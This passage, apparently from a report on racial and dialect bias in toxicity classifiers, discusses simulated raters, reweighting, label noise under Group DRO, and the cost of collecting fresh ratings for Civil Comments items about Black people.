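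Finding people to simulate is difficult. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that a model of this kind can imitate particular paid workers fairly well without being able to predict what Black readers in general would think. A site that selected five simulated Black raters would give extra weight to the views of the five people being simulated, including any dislikes and misunderstandings they brought to the job.

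For AAE, the panel would have to include raters who know the dialect. If none of the original raters did, rearranging their simulated votes can't add that knowledge. The method also needs votes linked to individual raters and some information about each rater. Goyal and colleagues' ratings at least record which pool each rater came from.

### Identity mentions, dialect and doubtful labels

Developers can use the identity columns in Civil Comments to balance comments about Black people directly. To balance dialect, they could estimate it from the text, as Xia and colleagues did, but they would also need harmless AAE comments, which are probably scarce in the collection. Adding Wikipedia articles wouldn't help because they aren't written in AAE. Someone would have to collect comments in the dialect and have AAE speakers confirm that they are harmless.

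Balancing can also magnify raters' mistakes. In the invented example, giving all four combinations of label and group mention equal total weight makes each toxic comment about the group count four times as much as a harmless one. A harmless comment that raters wrongly called toxic therefore counts four times as much as it should, and as an example of toxicity. Automatic feature reweighting can also magnify these mistakes, because it gives the most weight to comments whose labels differ from a first model's predictions. Some of those are unusual examples that the classifier needs, but others are comments that the first model classified correctly and the raters mislabeled.

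Jo and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on a set of bird photographs, where the background misleads the classifier much as a group's name does in comments. When they reversed 30% of the training labels at random, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. Their own method compares each training example with a small reference set instead of looking for examples that the model gets wrong, and its accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. But the reference set needs reliable labels, and the labels on comments about race are in doubt. Raters' mistakes are also not random, so the drop may be different for toxicity.

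In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), a study of Civil Comments, matching the raters more closely did little to reduce the bias. The researchers had neural networks generate labels for 878,620 comments and kept the original raters' labels for another 46,232. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the raters' labels gave the highest AUC, 0.949, compared with about 0.942 for the raters' labels alone. The average equality gap for harmless comments was smallest with the raters' labels alone, but it ranged only from 0.177 to 0.182 across the methods. With any of them, a harmless comment that mentions an identity group would get a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that doesn't about 68% of the time. The study calls the raters' labels "clean", but they are the same crowd votes used to train every other Civil Comments model.

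New ratings for comments about race would be affordable. If the other parts of the collection resemble the WILDS test set, about 16,000 of the comments with identity ratings mention Black people. Collecting fifteen new votes on each would take about 245,000 votes, fewer than the 382,500 that Goyal and colleagues have already collected. Jigsaw or anyone else could then use the new labels to balance the comments, and test the classifier on comments re-rated in the same way.
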